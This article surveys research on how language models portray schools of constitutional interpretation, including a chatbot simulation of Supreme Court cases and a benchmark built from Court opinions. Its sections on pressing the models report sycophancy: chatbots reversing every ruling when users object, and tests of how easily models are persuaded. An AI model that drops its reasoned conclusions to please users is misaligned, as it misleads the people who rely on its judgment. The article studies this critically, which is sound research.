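# How well language models represent the views of ideological and interpretive communities

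## What it means to represent a community's views

People often use large language models to represent other people's views. A researcher may ask a model to answer a survey as a Republican would, and a law student may ask it to argue a case as a particular school of judges would. An instruction to answer as a given person or member of a group is called a persona prompt. The response is usually fluent, but that is no evidence that members of the group would agree with it. Checking whether they would requires an independent account of what the group thinks and why. Schools of legal thought are a convenient place to begin because their members publish their reasons at length and argue with one another in print.

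### One question, three answers

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bars "cruel and unusual punishments". Does it bar the death penalty?

Antonin Scalia, a Supreme Court justice from 1986 to 2016, argued on originalist grounds that the Constitution allows the death penalty in *God's Justice and Ours*, a 2002 essay in First Things. Originalists hold that a constitutional provision keeps the meaning it had at adoption, and that this meaning should constrain judges. Scalia reasoned that American law plainly allowed execution when the Eighth Amendment took effect, for horse-thieving as well as murder, so the amendment does not forbid it now. He called such a Constitution "dead" or, as he preferred, "enduring". In his view, Congress and the state legislatures may abolish the death penalty whenever they wish, but judges may not.

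Justice William Brennan (1985) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Constitution of the United States*. He defended living constitutionalism, the view that constitutional meaning may develop as society changes, and held that the ultimate question was "what do the words of the text mean in our time?" He read the amendment as requiring the state to respect the intrinsic worth of human beings even when it punishes them. Execution, he argued, denies that worth entirely and is therefore unconstitutional "under all circumstances". He conceded that most of his fellow justices, and apparently most of his fellow citizens, disagreed.

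The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin took a third route. He was an interpretivist, who held that the law includes the principles that best fit and justify past legal practice. Ryan Fortson's *Was Justice Antonin Scalia Hercules?* (2021) reconstructs a published exchange in which Dworkin and Scalia disagreed over the same clause. Dworkin thought it could prohibit either the punishments people generally considered cruel when it was drafted or, as an abstract principle, punishments that are in fact cruel and unusual. He favored the abstract principle, arguing that drafters who wanted the narrower rule would have used narrower words. A judge who follows him has to work out what cruelty is, which a survey of opinion in 1791 cannot settle. Pomona College's *Dworkin vs. Scalia* (2020), a set of notes for a philosophy class, points out that Dworkin denied that the Constitution obviously permits capital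 punishment but did not say that it forbids it, though he probably thought so.

A yes-or-no tally would put Brennan and Dworkin on one side and Scalia on the other, but their reasoning divides them differently. Scalia replied to Dworkin that they both followed "semantic intention", meaning what the text was used to say rather than what its drafters hoped it would achieve. He also agreed that the Eighth Amendment states an abstract principle. They disagreed about what determines that principle's content. Scalia, unlike Dworkin, tied it to the moral perceptions of the founding period.

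### The schools in terms their members would accept

Lawrence Solum, an originalist, defines originalism by two claims in *Originalism Versus Living Constitutionalism* (2019). The Fixation Thesis holds that the meaning of each provision is fixed when it is drafted. The Constraint Principle holds that constitutional practice should, at a minimum, be consistent with that meaning. Under both claims, new facts can still require new doctrine, as the internet has for free speech, and a vague provision may rule out some outcomes without determining which of the others is correct.

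Scalia's originalism applied textualism, the view that one should read a legal text by what its words meant to readers, not by what its authors intended or hoped to achieve. Fortson recounts one of Scalia's examples, in which a New York church hired a pastor from England when a federal statute made it illegal to help bring a foreigner into the country "to perform labor or service of any kind". In 1892 the Supreme Court excused the church, reasoning that Congress must have intended to cover only manual labor. Scalia thought this indefensible because the statute's words covered the pastor and, in his view, it is not a court's job to repair foolish statutes.

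Living constitutionalism is harder to define in terms that all its supposed members would accept. Solum reserves the name for nonoriginalist theories on which constitutional practice can and should change with circumstances and values. The law professor David Strauss, who defends the idea, describes a living constitution as one that evolves and adapts without formal amendment (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Living Constitution*). But Stephen Griffin, in *How to Make the Debate Great*, a recent reply to Solum, objects that the generic label misdescribes originalism's opponents. He argues that their approach to interpretation is pluralistic, drawing on several kinds of argument, and rests on a historical claim that the Constitution has changed outside the amendment process. Solum also cites a scholar who rejects "living constitutionalism" as close to a contradiction in terms.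 A prompt that asks a model to speak as a living constitutionalist therefore uses a label that some of the people it is meant to cover would reject.

Under Dworkin's interpretivism, a ruling must cohere with earlier decisions, and where several candidates do, the judge must choose the one that gives the legal record its best moral justification. Dworkin called this "law as integrity". In *The Arduous Virtue of Fidelity*, a reprint of a 1997 lecture, Dworkin (2015) applied the idea to the Constitution, arguing that interpreters should seek a principled reading that unifies the text of particular clauses, the structure of the whole document and the history of its enforcement. That reading may sometimes contradict what the text alone would best support.

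Legal interpretivism holds that moral principles explain why the acts of legislatures and courts change people's legal rights, and that the same principles therefore determine how those acts change them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretivism* gives examples. If statutes matter partly because people deserve fair notice of what the state will demand, their plain wording should count heavily, and courts should read criminal statutes narrowly. If the government should treat like cases alike, past rulings should bind later courts. Legal positivists, Dworkin's main opponents, hold that legal rights ultimately rest on social facts, such as what an institution enacted, and treat the moral force of those rights as a separate question.

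"Interpretivism" also had an earlier American meaning, close to the opposite of Dworkin's. In 1975 Thomas Grey, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished judges who interpret the written Constitution from judges who enforce principles found outside it. John Hart Ely took up the distinction in his 1980 book *Democracy and Distrust*. *John Hart Ely would disown Comparative Political Process Theory* (Bryan Dennis Tiojanco, 2024) quotes Ely's definition, under which interpretivists confine judges to norms "stated or clearly implicit in the written Constitution". Noninterpretivists let judges go further. The outside sources Ely rejected included natural law, reason, tradition and the judge's own values. Dworkin's judge, who asks which principle best justifies the legal record, does much of what Ely's interpretivist may not do. A model given only the word "interpretivist" has to guess which school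 the user means, and an answer that blends the two represents neither school.

Formalism and realism are views about how judges decide cases of any kind. Formalists say that judges do, or at least should, decide by legal rules alone. Realists say that other considerations, such as sympathy for one of the parties, also influence judges. Realists don't necessarily think judges should decide this way.

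### Interpretive communities

The literary theorist Stanley Fish gave groups like these a general name, interpretive communities. In essays collected in *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), Fish asked why some readers agree about a poem while others reading the same words do not. He answered that readers belong to communities whose members share strategies for reading, and that these strategies determine what a reader notices in a text and what counts as evidence for a claim about it. Two members of one community can disagree and still recognize each other's arguments as arguments, which members of different communities may fail to do. For example, an originalist treats a founding-era dictionary as strong evidence, while Brennan would still ask what the words mean in our own time.

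Unlike an interpretive community, a political party is held together by support for candidates and, loosely, a set of positions, which voters may hold for any reason. Members of a demographic group, such as women over sixty, need not share any view. Representing either kind of group is largely a matter of getting right how many members hold each view. Representing an interpretive community also depends on whether the argument is sound by the community's own rules. For example, someone who upholds the death penalty because murderers deserve to die may vote with the originalists, but has not given an originalist argument.

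The categories overlap, so it is easy to substitute one for another. Conservatives such as Robert Bork and Edwin Meese promoted originalism in the 1970s and 1980s to rein in what they saw as judicial excess, and many people still treat it as a party's legal philosophy. Solum reports that two scholars called it Orwellian to use the word for a method that does not lead to conservative results. He disagrees, and Scalia's record on police searches supports his view. In 2001 Scalia wrote the opinion requiring police to get a warrant before scanning a home with a thermal imager, reasoning that the Fourth Amendment preserves the degree of privacy from the government that people had when it was adopted. A model that took "originalist" to mean "conservative who favors the police" would probably get that case wrong.

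### Three things a model may do

If a user asks a model whether the Constitution permits the death penalty and specifies no viewpoint, the reply is the model's default answer. It may resemble some group's view, and researchers can measure how closely, but the user hasn't asked the model to speak for any group.

The user might instead ask what originalists think about the question, which calls for a description. A good description is written from outside the group and can report disagreement within it, as an encyclopedia entry would.

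A user might also ask the model to decide the case as an originalist. This is harder than describing originalism, because the model has to reason as a member of the school, committing to one argument and applying it to facts that don't appear in the school's founding texts. A model could recite the Fixation Thesis without error and still be unable to apply a text from 1791 to a thermal imager. Describing a school well is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason within it, and a default answer is not evidence of either ability.

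### Four ways to fail

A model fails most obviously when it attributes the wrong position to someone, for example by having Scalia say that the Constitution requires the death penalty or that no legislature may abolish it.

A portrayal can also give the right position for the wrong reasons. Scalia's essay would make this an easy mistake, since most of it defends capital punishment on moral and religious grounds as just retribution. Scalia opens by saying that those views have nothing to do with how he votes, and adds that a judge who thought execution immoral should resign rather than bend the law. A model that had Scalia uphold a death sentence because retribution is just would match his vote but misstate his jurisprudence. Such errors can lead to wrong predictions, as Ely's career shows. Though Ely liked the moral and political outcome of *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognized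 a constitutional right to abortion, he called it "a very bad decision" because he could not find the right in the Constitution. Inferring his legal view from his politics would have given the wrong answer in 1973 but the right one by 1992, when the Court reaffirmed *Roe* and Ely wrote to the justices to approve.

Caricature exaggerates the traits that set a group apart. Researchers have proposed formal measures of it, but Justices Scalia and Brennan also provide examples in how they described opposing views. Scalia wrote that for a living constitutionalist, a punishment that is immoral is "(hey, presto!) automatically unconstitutional". Yet Brennan had expressly denied that justices may rule by their personal moral preferences, and said they must seek the community's interpretation. Brennan called the search for the framers' intentions "arrogance cloaked as humility", but Scalia said he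 looked for the original meaning of the text, not for what the draftsmen intended. Brennan's description better fits Meese, whom he was answering and who called for a jurisprudence of original intention in 1985. A fair description can become a caricature when a group's views change. Solum says that originalists gave up on intent more than thirty years before he wrote, and complains that the *Oxford English Dictionary* still defines the school by it.

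Flattening loses the disagreement and variety within a group. If a model simulated a hundred originalists and they all answered as Scalia would, each would be plausible, but together they would misrepresent the group. Eric Berger's critique *Originalism's Pretenses* (2013) distinguishes four things that originalists may look for: what the framers intended, what the ratifiers understood, how either group expected a provision to apply, and what its words meant to the public. These can give opposite answers. The people who adopted the Fourteenth Amendment in 1868 probably did not expect its guarantee of equal protection to reach sex discrimination, but the text extends the guarantee to "any person", and women were persons in 1868. Scalia had argued at times that the clause did not cover sex discrimination, but said in 2013 that "of course" it covers women. Originalists also disagree about the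 death penalty more than Scalia's essay suggests. Some read "unusual" as "contrary to long usage", which would allow a traditional punishment to become unusual once it has fallen out of use. Interpretivists disagree about whether moral principles correct and supplement the rules that institutions lay down, or determine from the start what those institutions' acts contribute to the law.

The way developers train models gives some reason to expect stereotyped answers. As Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a model first learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and produces likely continuations, and developers then tune it on human preferences. If much of the text about a school of thought comes from its critics, or from a time when its members thought differently, the most likely continuation may be the critics' version or an outdated one. Tuning could strengthen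 the effect if raters reward answers that sound the way they expect an originalist to sound.

### What to check a portrayal against

To detect any of these failures, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is evidence from outside the model of what the group really says. Evaluators commonly use four kinds.

- Survey answers from members can expose a wrong position, and they can expose flattening because they show how opinion spreads across the group, but a ticked box seldom reveals the reasons behind it.
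- Past opinions, such as a justice's published rulings, contain reasons as well as verdicts, but they cannot show what their author would say about a new question, and a model that has seen them in training may be repeating them.
- Expert labels, where specialists classify a text by the school or method it reflects, can catch bad reasoning that a survey would miss, but they cannot correct for the experts' own disputes about where a school begins and ends.
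- Members' own verdicts, which come from in-group judges who rate whether a portrayal of their group is right, are well placed to catch caricature, and they underlie the ideological Turing test, in which a statement passes if adherents cannot tell it from a real adherent's; one member's approval, however, cannot show that the portrayal covers the rest.

These standards can also contradict one another. Dworkin classed Scalia as an "expectation" originalist, someone who gives a clause the consequences its makers expected it to have. Fortson calls this a misidentification and "a bit of a stereotype", and Scalia rejected it, saying he would certainly apply the Eighth Amendment to tortures unknown in the eighteenth century. Dworkin's description therefore fails the in-group standard. But Dworkin knew how Scalia described himself and charged that he did not stick to that description. Berger similarly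 complains that originalist justices in general move among intentions, expectations and public meanings from case to case. An evaluator who used a justice's rulings as the standard might therefore accept a description that the justice would reject.

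## Two chatbots decide abortion and affirmative action as originalists and as living constitutionalists

In *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, the law professors Andrew Coan and Harry Surden asked two chatbots to decide two real Supreme Court cases, first with no instructions about method and then as members of particular schools of constitutional interpretation. They used Claude 3 Opus and ChatGPT running GPT-4, both leading models in early 2024. Both had successors by the time the article went to press, so the results describe 2024 models, not those in use now.

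The abortion question, from *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, was whether every ban on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, is unconstitutional. The affirmative action question, from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, was whether the Supreme Court should overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger*, a 2003 decision that let universities consider an applicant's race. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in *Dobbs* in 2022 and ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. Coan and Surden told the models to apply the law as it stood on June 1, 2022, before either ruling.

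### Four prompts

Every prompt instructed the model to write a three-page opinion as a Supreme Court justice, beginning with a clear yes or no. One version did not specify a method of constitutional interpretation, so the model had to choose one as well as decide how to rule. Another specified a liberal, living-constitutionalist approach like that of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall.

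The remaining two versions specified originalism. The short one described the justice only as committed to "original-public-meaning originalism", which reads the words as the public understood them when they were adopted. The long one added a theory of what to do when that meaning is unclear. Under this theory, a meaning was settled only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognized it. Otherwise, the question fell into what originalists call the "construction zone", where the justice could weigh precedent, the structure of the Constitution, the competence of courts, prudence and moral reasoning.

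Claude and ChatGPT gave the same answer to every prompt:

| Instruction | Bans on abortion before viability | Race-conscious admissions |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | All unconstitutional | Allowed |
| Living constitutionalism | All unconstitutional | Allowed |
| Originalism, short description | Not all unconstitutional | Not allowed |
| Originalism, long description | All unconstitutional | Reported inconsistently |

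The last entry reflects a contradiction in the article. In its table of results, both models overrule *Grutter* under the long description, but according to its discussion, they found the original meaning indeterminate on both questions and kept precedent on both. Coan and Surden's two short summaries, *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024) and a post on the law blog Balkinization, don't settle which version is correct.

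When not told which interpretive method to use, both models followed the precedents then in force. Coan and Surden had expected this, because a system that predicts likely text should tend toward established law. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) later tested such default answers more broadly by telling a range of models to pretend to be a justice and vote on 1,749 Supreme Court cases. Most models agreed with the Court's two ideological sides at similar rates. The justices decide many cases unanimously or nearly so, which weakens this result as evidence of neutrality.

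The living-constitutionalist answers fit the two justices' records. Brennan and Marshall both joined the majority in *Roe*, and in 1978 both voted to uphold a medical school's race-conscious admissions program. But the models had already given the same answers with no method named, so the instruction may have had no effect. A better test would use a question on which Brennan rejected precedent, such as the death penalty, which the Court allows but he thought unconstitutional in all circumstances. If a model writing as Brennan upheld it, the model would be giving its default answer instead of his.

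The originalist instruction clearly had an effect, since the short description reversed both rulings. The long description switched the abortion ruling back. Coan and Surden ran only a handful of queries and warn that their experiment is not robust, though they doubt that two models would agree this often by chance.

### Choosing the prompt

Coan and Surden conclude that using a model does not relieve anyone of moral and political judgment. They propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which judgment removed from one stage of a decision reappears at another. A judge who hands the abortion question to a chatbot avoids answering it directly, but still has to decide whether to ask for originalism and how to describe it. If the judge names no method, the model's answer will reflect one anyway. For example, Coan and Surden asked ChatGPT and Claude whether the Third Amendment, which bars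 the peacetime quartering of soldiers in a house without the owner's consent, would stop a state governor from moving into someone's home. ChatGPT said it would not, because a governor is not a soldier, while Claude said it would, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from the government.

The two descriptions of originalism support their conclusion, because choosing between them means taking a side in a dispute among originalists. The long prompt credits its approach to Lawrence Solum, but Coan and Surden note that Solum put the threshold between 60 and 90 percent, and they chose 75. Some originalists would reject the construction zone altogether. Berger cites John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who would instead have judges apply the interpretive rules people accepted when the Constitution was adopted. To them, a prompt that invites moral reasoning whenever the public meaning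 is unclear would not describe originalism done properly. Even a one-line definition requires choosing a side. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), which a later section covers, defines the school by "original understanding", not public meaning.

Telling a model to rule as Brennan instead of Scalia should change its answer, because identical rulings would represent at least one of them badly. But rewording a prompt often changes the answer even when the meaning stays the same, and it shouldn't. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) reexamined other scholars' experiments with models as legal interpreters and found that small changes to the model, its settings or its input could alter the outcome of a case. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that slight changes in a question's format could produce very different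 conclusions, and that the models' answers matched people's moderately at best. Coan and Surden did not try several wordings of the same short instruction, so their results cannot show how much of the reversal depended on its exact form.

### Pressing the models to reconsider

Coan and Surden then argued against each answer. When ChatGPT, writing as a liberal living constitutionalist, found the abortion bans unconstitutional, they raised the standard objections that the Constitution never mentions abortion, that reasonable people disagree about it, and that justices lack the democratic legitimacy of state legislatures. They also argued that lower courts had struggled to apply the existing test and that abortion was widely illegal when the states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, the basis for *Roe*, in 1868. They told the model to consider all this and rewrite its decision.

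Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. The request may have encouraged it, since "rewrite your decision" can mean "write a different one." Coan and Surden considered the reversals the simulation's most striking result and asked which of a model's two answers a judge should treat as its real conclusion.

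The reversals are also evidence that the models portray interpretive schools poorly. Brennan had already heard some of these objections in *Roe*, where Justice William Rehnquist's dissent pointed to the many abortion restrictions in force in 1868, and Brennan stayed with the majority. A living constitutionalist can reply that the practices of 1868 do not settle what liberty requires now. A faithful portrayal would include that reply, or at least explain why it fails. A model that drops the position at the first objection has stated a living constitutionalist's conclusion without the commitments that support it.

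No one appears to have published a direct rerun of the simulation on newer models. The nearest test is in Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). They point out that a good judge must be open to persuasion, but not so open that the better advocate always wins. They used 15 appellate cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, each with at least one dissenting judge. Each model decided the case from the facts and the legal issue alone, and then received an argument for the opposite side, either by itself or along with the model's own earlier answer, as in Coan and Surden's simulation.

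With the larger of two reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision 11 percent of the time when given only the argument and 55 percent when also given its earlier answer. For GPT-5.1 the rates were 17 and 11 percent, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they were 7 and 10 percent. Two small models changed their decisions more than 80 percent of the time either way. Suttle and Lillis attribute Claude's increase to sycophancy, which largely disappeared when the model was given both sides' arguments at once. But swapping the order of the parties and their arguments then changed between 11 and 18 percent of the decisions by Claude, GPT-5.1 and Gemini.

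So not all language models constantly reverse themselves, and two of the three large models were fairly steady. But Suttle and Lillis told their models to decide as a court in the relevant country would, without assigning a school of interpretation, so we can't tell from their results whether a newer model would keep reasoning as an originalist under pressure. Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026) tried assigning judicial philosophies to GPT, in an experiment modeled on one with human judges.

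### Originalism or conservatism

When given the short description of originalism, both models reached the result that American conservatives favored in both cases. They may have reasoned as originalists, or the word "originalism" may appear so often alongside conservative positions in the training text that it worked as an instruction to rule conservatively. Coan and Surden raise the second possibility to explain the affirmative action answers, which surprised them. They report that scholars broadly agree that the Fourteenth Amendment, as the public first understood it, allows affirmative action.

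They cite Mark Graber's work on the Second Freedmen's Bureau Bill. The Freedmen's Bureau was a federal agency that helped formerly enslaved people after the Civil War, and the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment also voted to extend the agency's work. If those legislators saw no conflict between equal protection and laws meant to help Black Americans, "equal protection" probably did not forbid every such law.

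Not all originalist judges have accepted this. In his concurrence in *Students for Fair Admissions*, Justice Clarence Thomas defended a "colorblind" Constitution on originalist grounds, arguing that the Freedmen's Bureau laws helped freedmen, a category defined by past enslavement and not by race. An originalist can therefore vote either way, and the models' votes alone are not enough to tell how they reached them. The models may also have been repeating material from their training data. Both rulings, and the fact that originalist justices had joined them, were public before Coan and Surden ran the simulation. Telling a model to apply the law of June 2022 does not remove later events from its training data.

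The chatbots' opinions would be more informative than their votes. An originalist opinion on affirmative action has to address the Reconstruction-era laws, either by accepting them as evidence or by explaining them away as Thomas did. An opinion that relied on unfairness to rejected applicants would reach the same result as Thomas without using his method. Coan and Surden report the yes-or-no answers but do not assess the arguments behind them.

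A researcher could also test whether the models respond to the label or the method. One prompt would ask for a conservative justice without naming a method, and another would describe originalism without using the word, as the view that a provision's meaning was fixed at adoption and binds judges today. If the models reproduced the original results for the conservative justice but not for the unnamed method, political association would be the likelier explanation. The researcher could then add historical evidence to some prompts and a policy argument of equal length to others. An originalist should give more weight to a law from 1866 than to a claim that employers value diversity. The researcher would need to compare the two because models like those of 2024 might change their answer in response to almost anything.

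Other disagreements among originalists would make good test questions:

- On abortion, the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin, who considers himself an originalist, has argued that original meaning supports a right to it. Scalia thought the Constitution was silent on the matter.
- On sex discrimination, Berger finds most persuasive the argument of Steven Calabresi and Julia Rickert that the Fourteenth Amendment bans all systems of caste, including those based on sex. Someone could reply that "equal protection of the laws" was a term of art that referred only to race. Berger adds that a reasonable person in 1868 might have believed both that the amendment abolished caste and that it left laws about women alone. Originalism by itself does not determine which belief should control.
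- On treaties, several of the Constitution's framers suggested that they should take effect without further legislation, while many members of the state ratifying conventions apparently disagreed. An originalist who follows the framers' intentions may therefore reach a different answer from one who follows the ratifiers' understanding.

The treaty question may be the most useful of these because it has little connection to present-day party politics. A model that associated originalism with conservatism could not use that association to answer it, and would have to work from the historical evidence. The sex discrimination question could test whether a model treats originalists as if they all agreed, since they are divided on it.

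Associating originalism with conservatism is arguably not an error. In *Picking principles*, von Boehm-Bezing and Trinn contend that weaknesses within originalism make it unlikely to constrain the justices who profess it. *Selective Originalism and Judicial Role Morality* describes a gun-rights case in which Justice Samuel Alito relied on precedent for the premise that the Due Process Clause makes fundamental rights binding on the states, but on original history for the content of the right to bear arms. In another case, Alito disdained a party's partial use of history as "halfway originalism". If originalist justices follow their politics when it conflicts with their theory, a model that voted conservatively could predict their rulings well. It would still misrepresent the theory they defend, and a user who asked for an originalist argument would not get one.

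### Old words and modern text

An originalist has to know what words meant when lawmakers adopted them, but language models learn mostly from recent text. Mirac Suzgun called this the temporal mismatch problem in the title of a talk listed by Stanford Law School. A model learns how to use a word from the passages in which it appears, so if nearly all of them are modern, the model may read a modern meaning into an old document. Helm (2026) also notes that most models train on text without explicit dates, even though word meanings shift over time.

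Article IV of the Constitution, for example, requires the federal government to protect the states against "domestic Violence". The phrase referred to riots and insurrections, but a modern reader is likely to think of abuse within a household. A model would probably interpret this phrase correctly, since modern writers have often explained it. The risk of misreading is greater for words whose change in meaning few people have noticed, because the training text contains no such explanation. The risk is also greater for an originalist persona than for a living constitutionalist one, because Brennan wanted to know what the words mean in our time, and modern text is reasonable evidence of that.

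Direct evidence about legal meaning is scarce, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) ran a related test in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A separate model they had trained to date texts most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples of period prose instead of one did not help.

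They also gave versions of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, extra training (fine-tuning) on about 200 period passages each. In one test, expert readers saw a real period passage beside three model-written answers to the same question and tried to pick the real one. They chose the real passage 56 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 percent and GPT-4o's answer 10 percent. Fine-tuning reduced the anachronism but did not remove it. Many of the passages concerned topics that people now understand differently, such as the cause of beriberi, so the readers could look for modern ideas as well as modern style.

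Training a model only on old text avoids the problem. Underwood and colleagues trained a small model on books published between 1880 and 1914. It matched the period's style far better than GPT-4o did, but its writing was less coherent. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) takes the same approach. The founding era would be harder to cover. According to AEI's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, Judge John Bush, who thinks AI could help judges with original meaning, cautioned that a database must be comprehensive enough for its period and that founding-era speech is difficult to capture.

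A modern model can also consult old sources directly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reported that Claude had improved over the previous year. It could already summarize William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, and by March 2026 it could also identify the sources he cited and read those available online. This gives the model better evidence, but it still interprets that evidence with language habits learned mostly from modern text.

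Someone also has to choose which historical sources a model should learn from. *What Is Original Public Meaning* (2024) argues that the Constitution was written in the language of the law, which often differs from ordinary speech. On that view, a model should learn from statutes and treatises. An originalist who looks for what ordinary citizens understood would prefer newspapers and letters. Coan and Surden's long prompt refers to 75 percent of the public, so it is based on the citizens' reading.

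Historians also accuse human originalists of anachronism. Gelles (2026), in *Sketching a History of “History” in Originalism*, recounts their complaint that originalists project a contemporary understanding of the text onto the founding era, a charge that originalists dispute. If the historians are right, a model that reads modern meanings into the Constitution could still represent originalists accurately, even though it would get the history wrong.

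### How consistently people apply these philosophies

It would be unfair to expect a model to apply a judicial philosophy more consistently than the people who endorse it. In *Do Americans Understand the Judicial Philosophies They Endorse?*, Armaly, Krewson and Lane (2026) measured how consistent those people are by surveying a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults in 2022 and an online sample of 483 legal professionals, mostly practicing attorneys, paralegals and legal assistants, in early 2025. Dolan (2026) reports their results in *Most Americans don’t actually understand the judicial philosophies they endorse*.

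Respondents first answered three questions: which judicial philosophy they preferred, whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed or can change, and whether judges should follow the original understanding or current views. On the first question, 44.5 percent of the public chose "not sure", compared with 23.7 percent of the professionals. Only about 30 percent of the public gave consistent answers to all three questions.

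Respondents then decided five hypothetical constitutional cases, on issues including gun ownership, political speech and the warnings police must give suspects. Each case offered an originalist outcome and a living-constitutionalist one, with hints about which was which. Legal professionals were about 32 percent more consistent across cases than the public. The researchers also compared each respondent's five decisions with their three earlier answers, which made fifteen possible matches. The professionals matched 54 percent of the time and the public 38 percent.

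These scores are low even for the professionals. Someone who declared a philosophy and then decided every case by coin toss would match about half the time. The public's score is even lower, probably because a respondent who answered "not sure" had no stated philosophy to match. Miles Armaly told Dolan that for many people a judicial philosophy is "more akin to a bumper sticker than a belief system".

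In Coan and Surden's simulation, by contrast, one added phrase changed both models' rulings in the expected direction on both questions. The two tests used different cases, so their scores are not comparable, but the contrast affects what counts as a good portrayal. A model meant to represent Americans who call themselves originalists should often depart from originalism, because those Americans often do. Having every simulated originalist apply the theory faithfully would make the group look far more uniform and better versed in theory than it is. A model meant to represent originalist scholars should meet a stricter standard, but the survey provides little evidence about those scholars.

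Researchers can't assume that self-described originalists simply vote as conservatives. Greene, Ansolabehere and Persily, in *Profiling Originalism*, found that conservative positions on political issues, concern for the rule of law and a libertarian outlook all predicted a preference for originalism. Krewson and Owens (2023), in *Judicial Philosophy and the Public's Support for Courts*, found experimentally that people's preferences among judicial philosophies did not merely reflect their ideology or party.

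The survey's scoring also depends on each case having a single originalist outcome. That may be reasonable when the question includes a hint, but originalists disagree about real cases. An originalist lawyer who ignored the hint, worked through the history and reached the other result would have lowered the professionals' score.

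## Reading judicial philosophy in 220 Supreme Court opinions

Coan and Surden recorded how two chatbots voted, but readers could not tell from the votes whether the chatbots had reasoned as originalists. To test a model's legal reasoning, researchers need arguments already labeled by philosophy. In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* introduced LePhilBench, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) built from Supreme Court opinions. In one task, a model reads an opinion and labels the philosophy behind it. In the other, the model gets a numerical summary of a justice's philosophy, without the justice's name, and predicts how that justice answered the legal question in a case. The researchers tested ten recent models from five companies.

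### The opinions and the questions

The researchers collected 489 cases that the Supreme Court decided between December 2005 and June 2025. Each had exactly one opinion of the Court, which explains the ruling, and exactly one dissent, which argues that the Court should have ruled the other way. For the test set, they chose the eleven justices who had written the most opinions, then took the five most recent cases in which each justice wrote for the Court and the five most recent in which each wrote the dissent. This gave 110 cases and 220 opinions. Each case has a key yes-or-no legal question, adapted from Oyez, a website about the Supreme Court, that the Court's opinion and the dissent answer differently.

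The selection makes comparison easy, but it leaves out unanimous cases and cases where the dissenters wrote separately because they disagreed with one another. The test set therefore contains more disagreement between the two sides than within each side.

A law professor helped design fourteen questions about each opinion. Options A and B name opposing views, and option C is "Unknown/Hard to Say".

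| Subject | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Law and morality | Natural law | Legal positivism |
| 2. Politics | American conservatism | American liberalism |
| 3. Equality | Same treatment for everyone | Different treatment to correct disadvantage |
| 4. Rules and consequences | Formalism | Pragmatism |
| 5. Role of judges | Judicial restraint | Judicial activism |
| 6. Justice | Fair procedures | Just outcomes |
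| 7. Government power | Skepticism | Deference |
| 8. Precedent | Following it | Revising it as conditions change |
| 9. Legal texts | Textualism | Purposivism (reading a law by its goals) |
| 10. Constitutional meaning | Originalism | Living constitutionalism |
| 11. Freedom and order | Freedom from interference | Social order and welfare |
| 12. Majorities and minorities | Majority will | Minority rights |
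| 13. Strength of rights | Rights as trumps | Rights balanced against public interests |
| 14. Number of meanings | One uniform meaning | Several reasonable meanings |

### How far trained readers agree

Three law-trained annotators answered all fourteen questions for every opinion, producing 9,240 labels. Two had taken the same undergraduate program at a leading US law school, where one is now studying to be a lawyer. The third is a master's student in legal theory in China who has studied American jurisprudence. They read both opinions in a case together, which took each annotator more than an hour per case. The researchers kept all three sets of labels instead of settling on one official answer because they considered the judgments partly subjective.

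Any two annotators chose the same option 69.08 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since there are only three options and some are chosen more often than others. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The annotators' kappa was 0.474, which by convention counts as moderate. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 41 percent of the time, and that the annotators achieved about 28 of the remaining 59 percentage points.

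Agreement varied widely by question. It was highest, between 76.4 and 81.2 percent, on formalism, judicial restraint, deference to government, textualism and uniform meaning. It was lowest on equality (50.8 percent) and politics (53.3 percent). Originalism was in neither group. Justices usually state their method openly in an opinion, but an opinion about a filing deadline, for example, gives little evidence of its author's political views, such as those on the welfare state.

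When experts disagree about the right label, no model can match all of them, so their disagreement limits any model's score. That limit is higher than 69 percent, the rate at which the annotators agree with one another. Suppose two annotators choose A and one chooses B. Only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, but a model that chooses A agrees with two of the three annotators. A model that always chose the most common label would therefore agree with the annotators more often than they agree with one another. Given their 69 percent agreement, the best possible score is between 79 and 85 percent, depending on how often all three gave different answers. A model that scores 69 percent is about as good as another annotator and still has room to improve.

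Training the annotators longer might raise the ceiling, but probably not by much. For *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023), four upper-year law students labeled paragraphs from Supreme Court opinions as formal, grand or neither. "Grand" is the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's name for reasoning that treats law as an unfinished enterprise and weighs social, political and economic consequences. The students measured their agreement every week for a semester, discussed the paragraphs they disagreed about, and revised their instructions. They reached 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance agreement. The two studies used different statistics and tasks, so 0.63 and 0.474 aren't directly comparable, but the students still disagreed after weeks of practice on a single well-known distinction.

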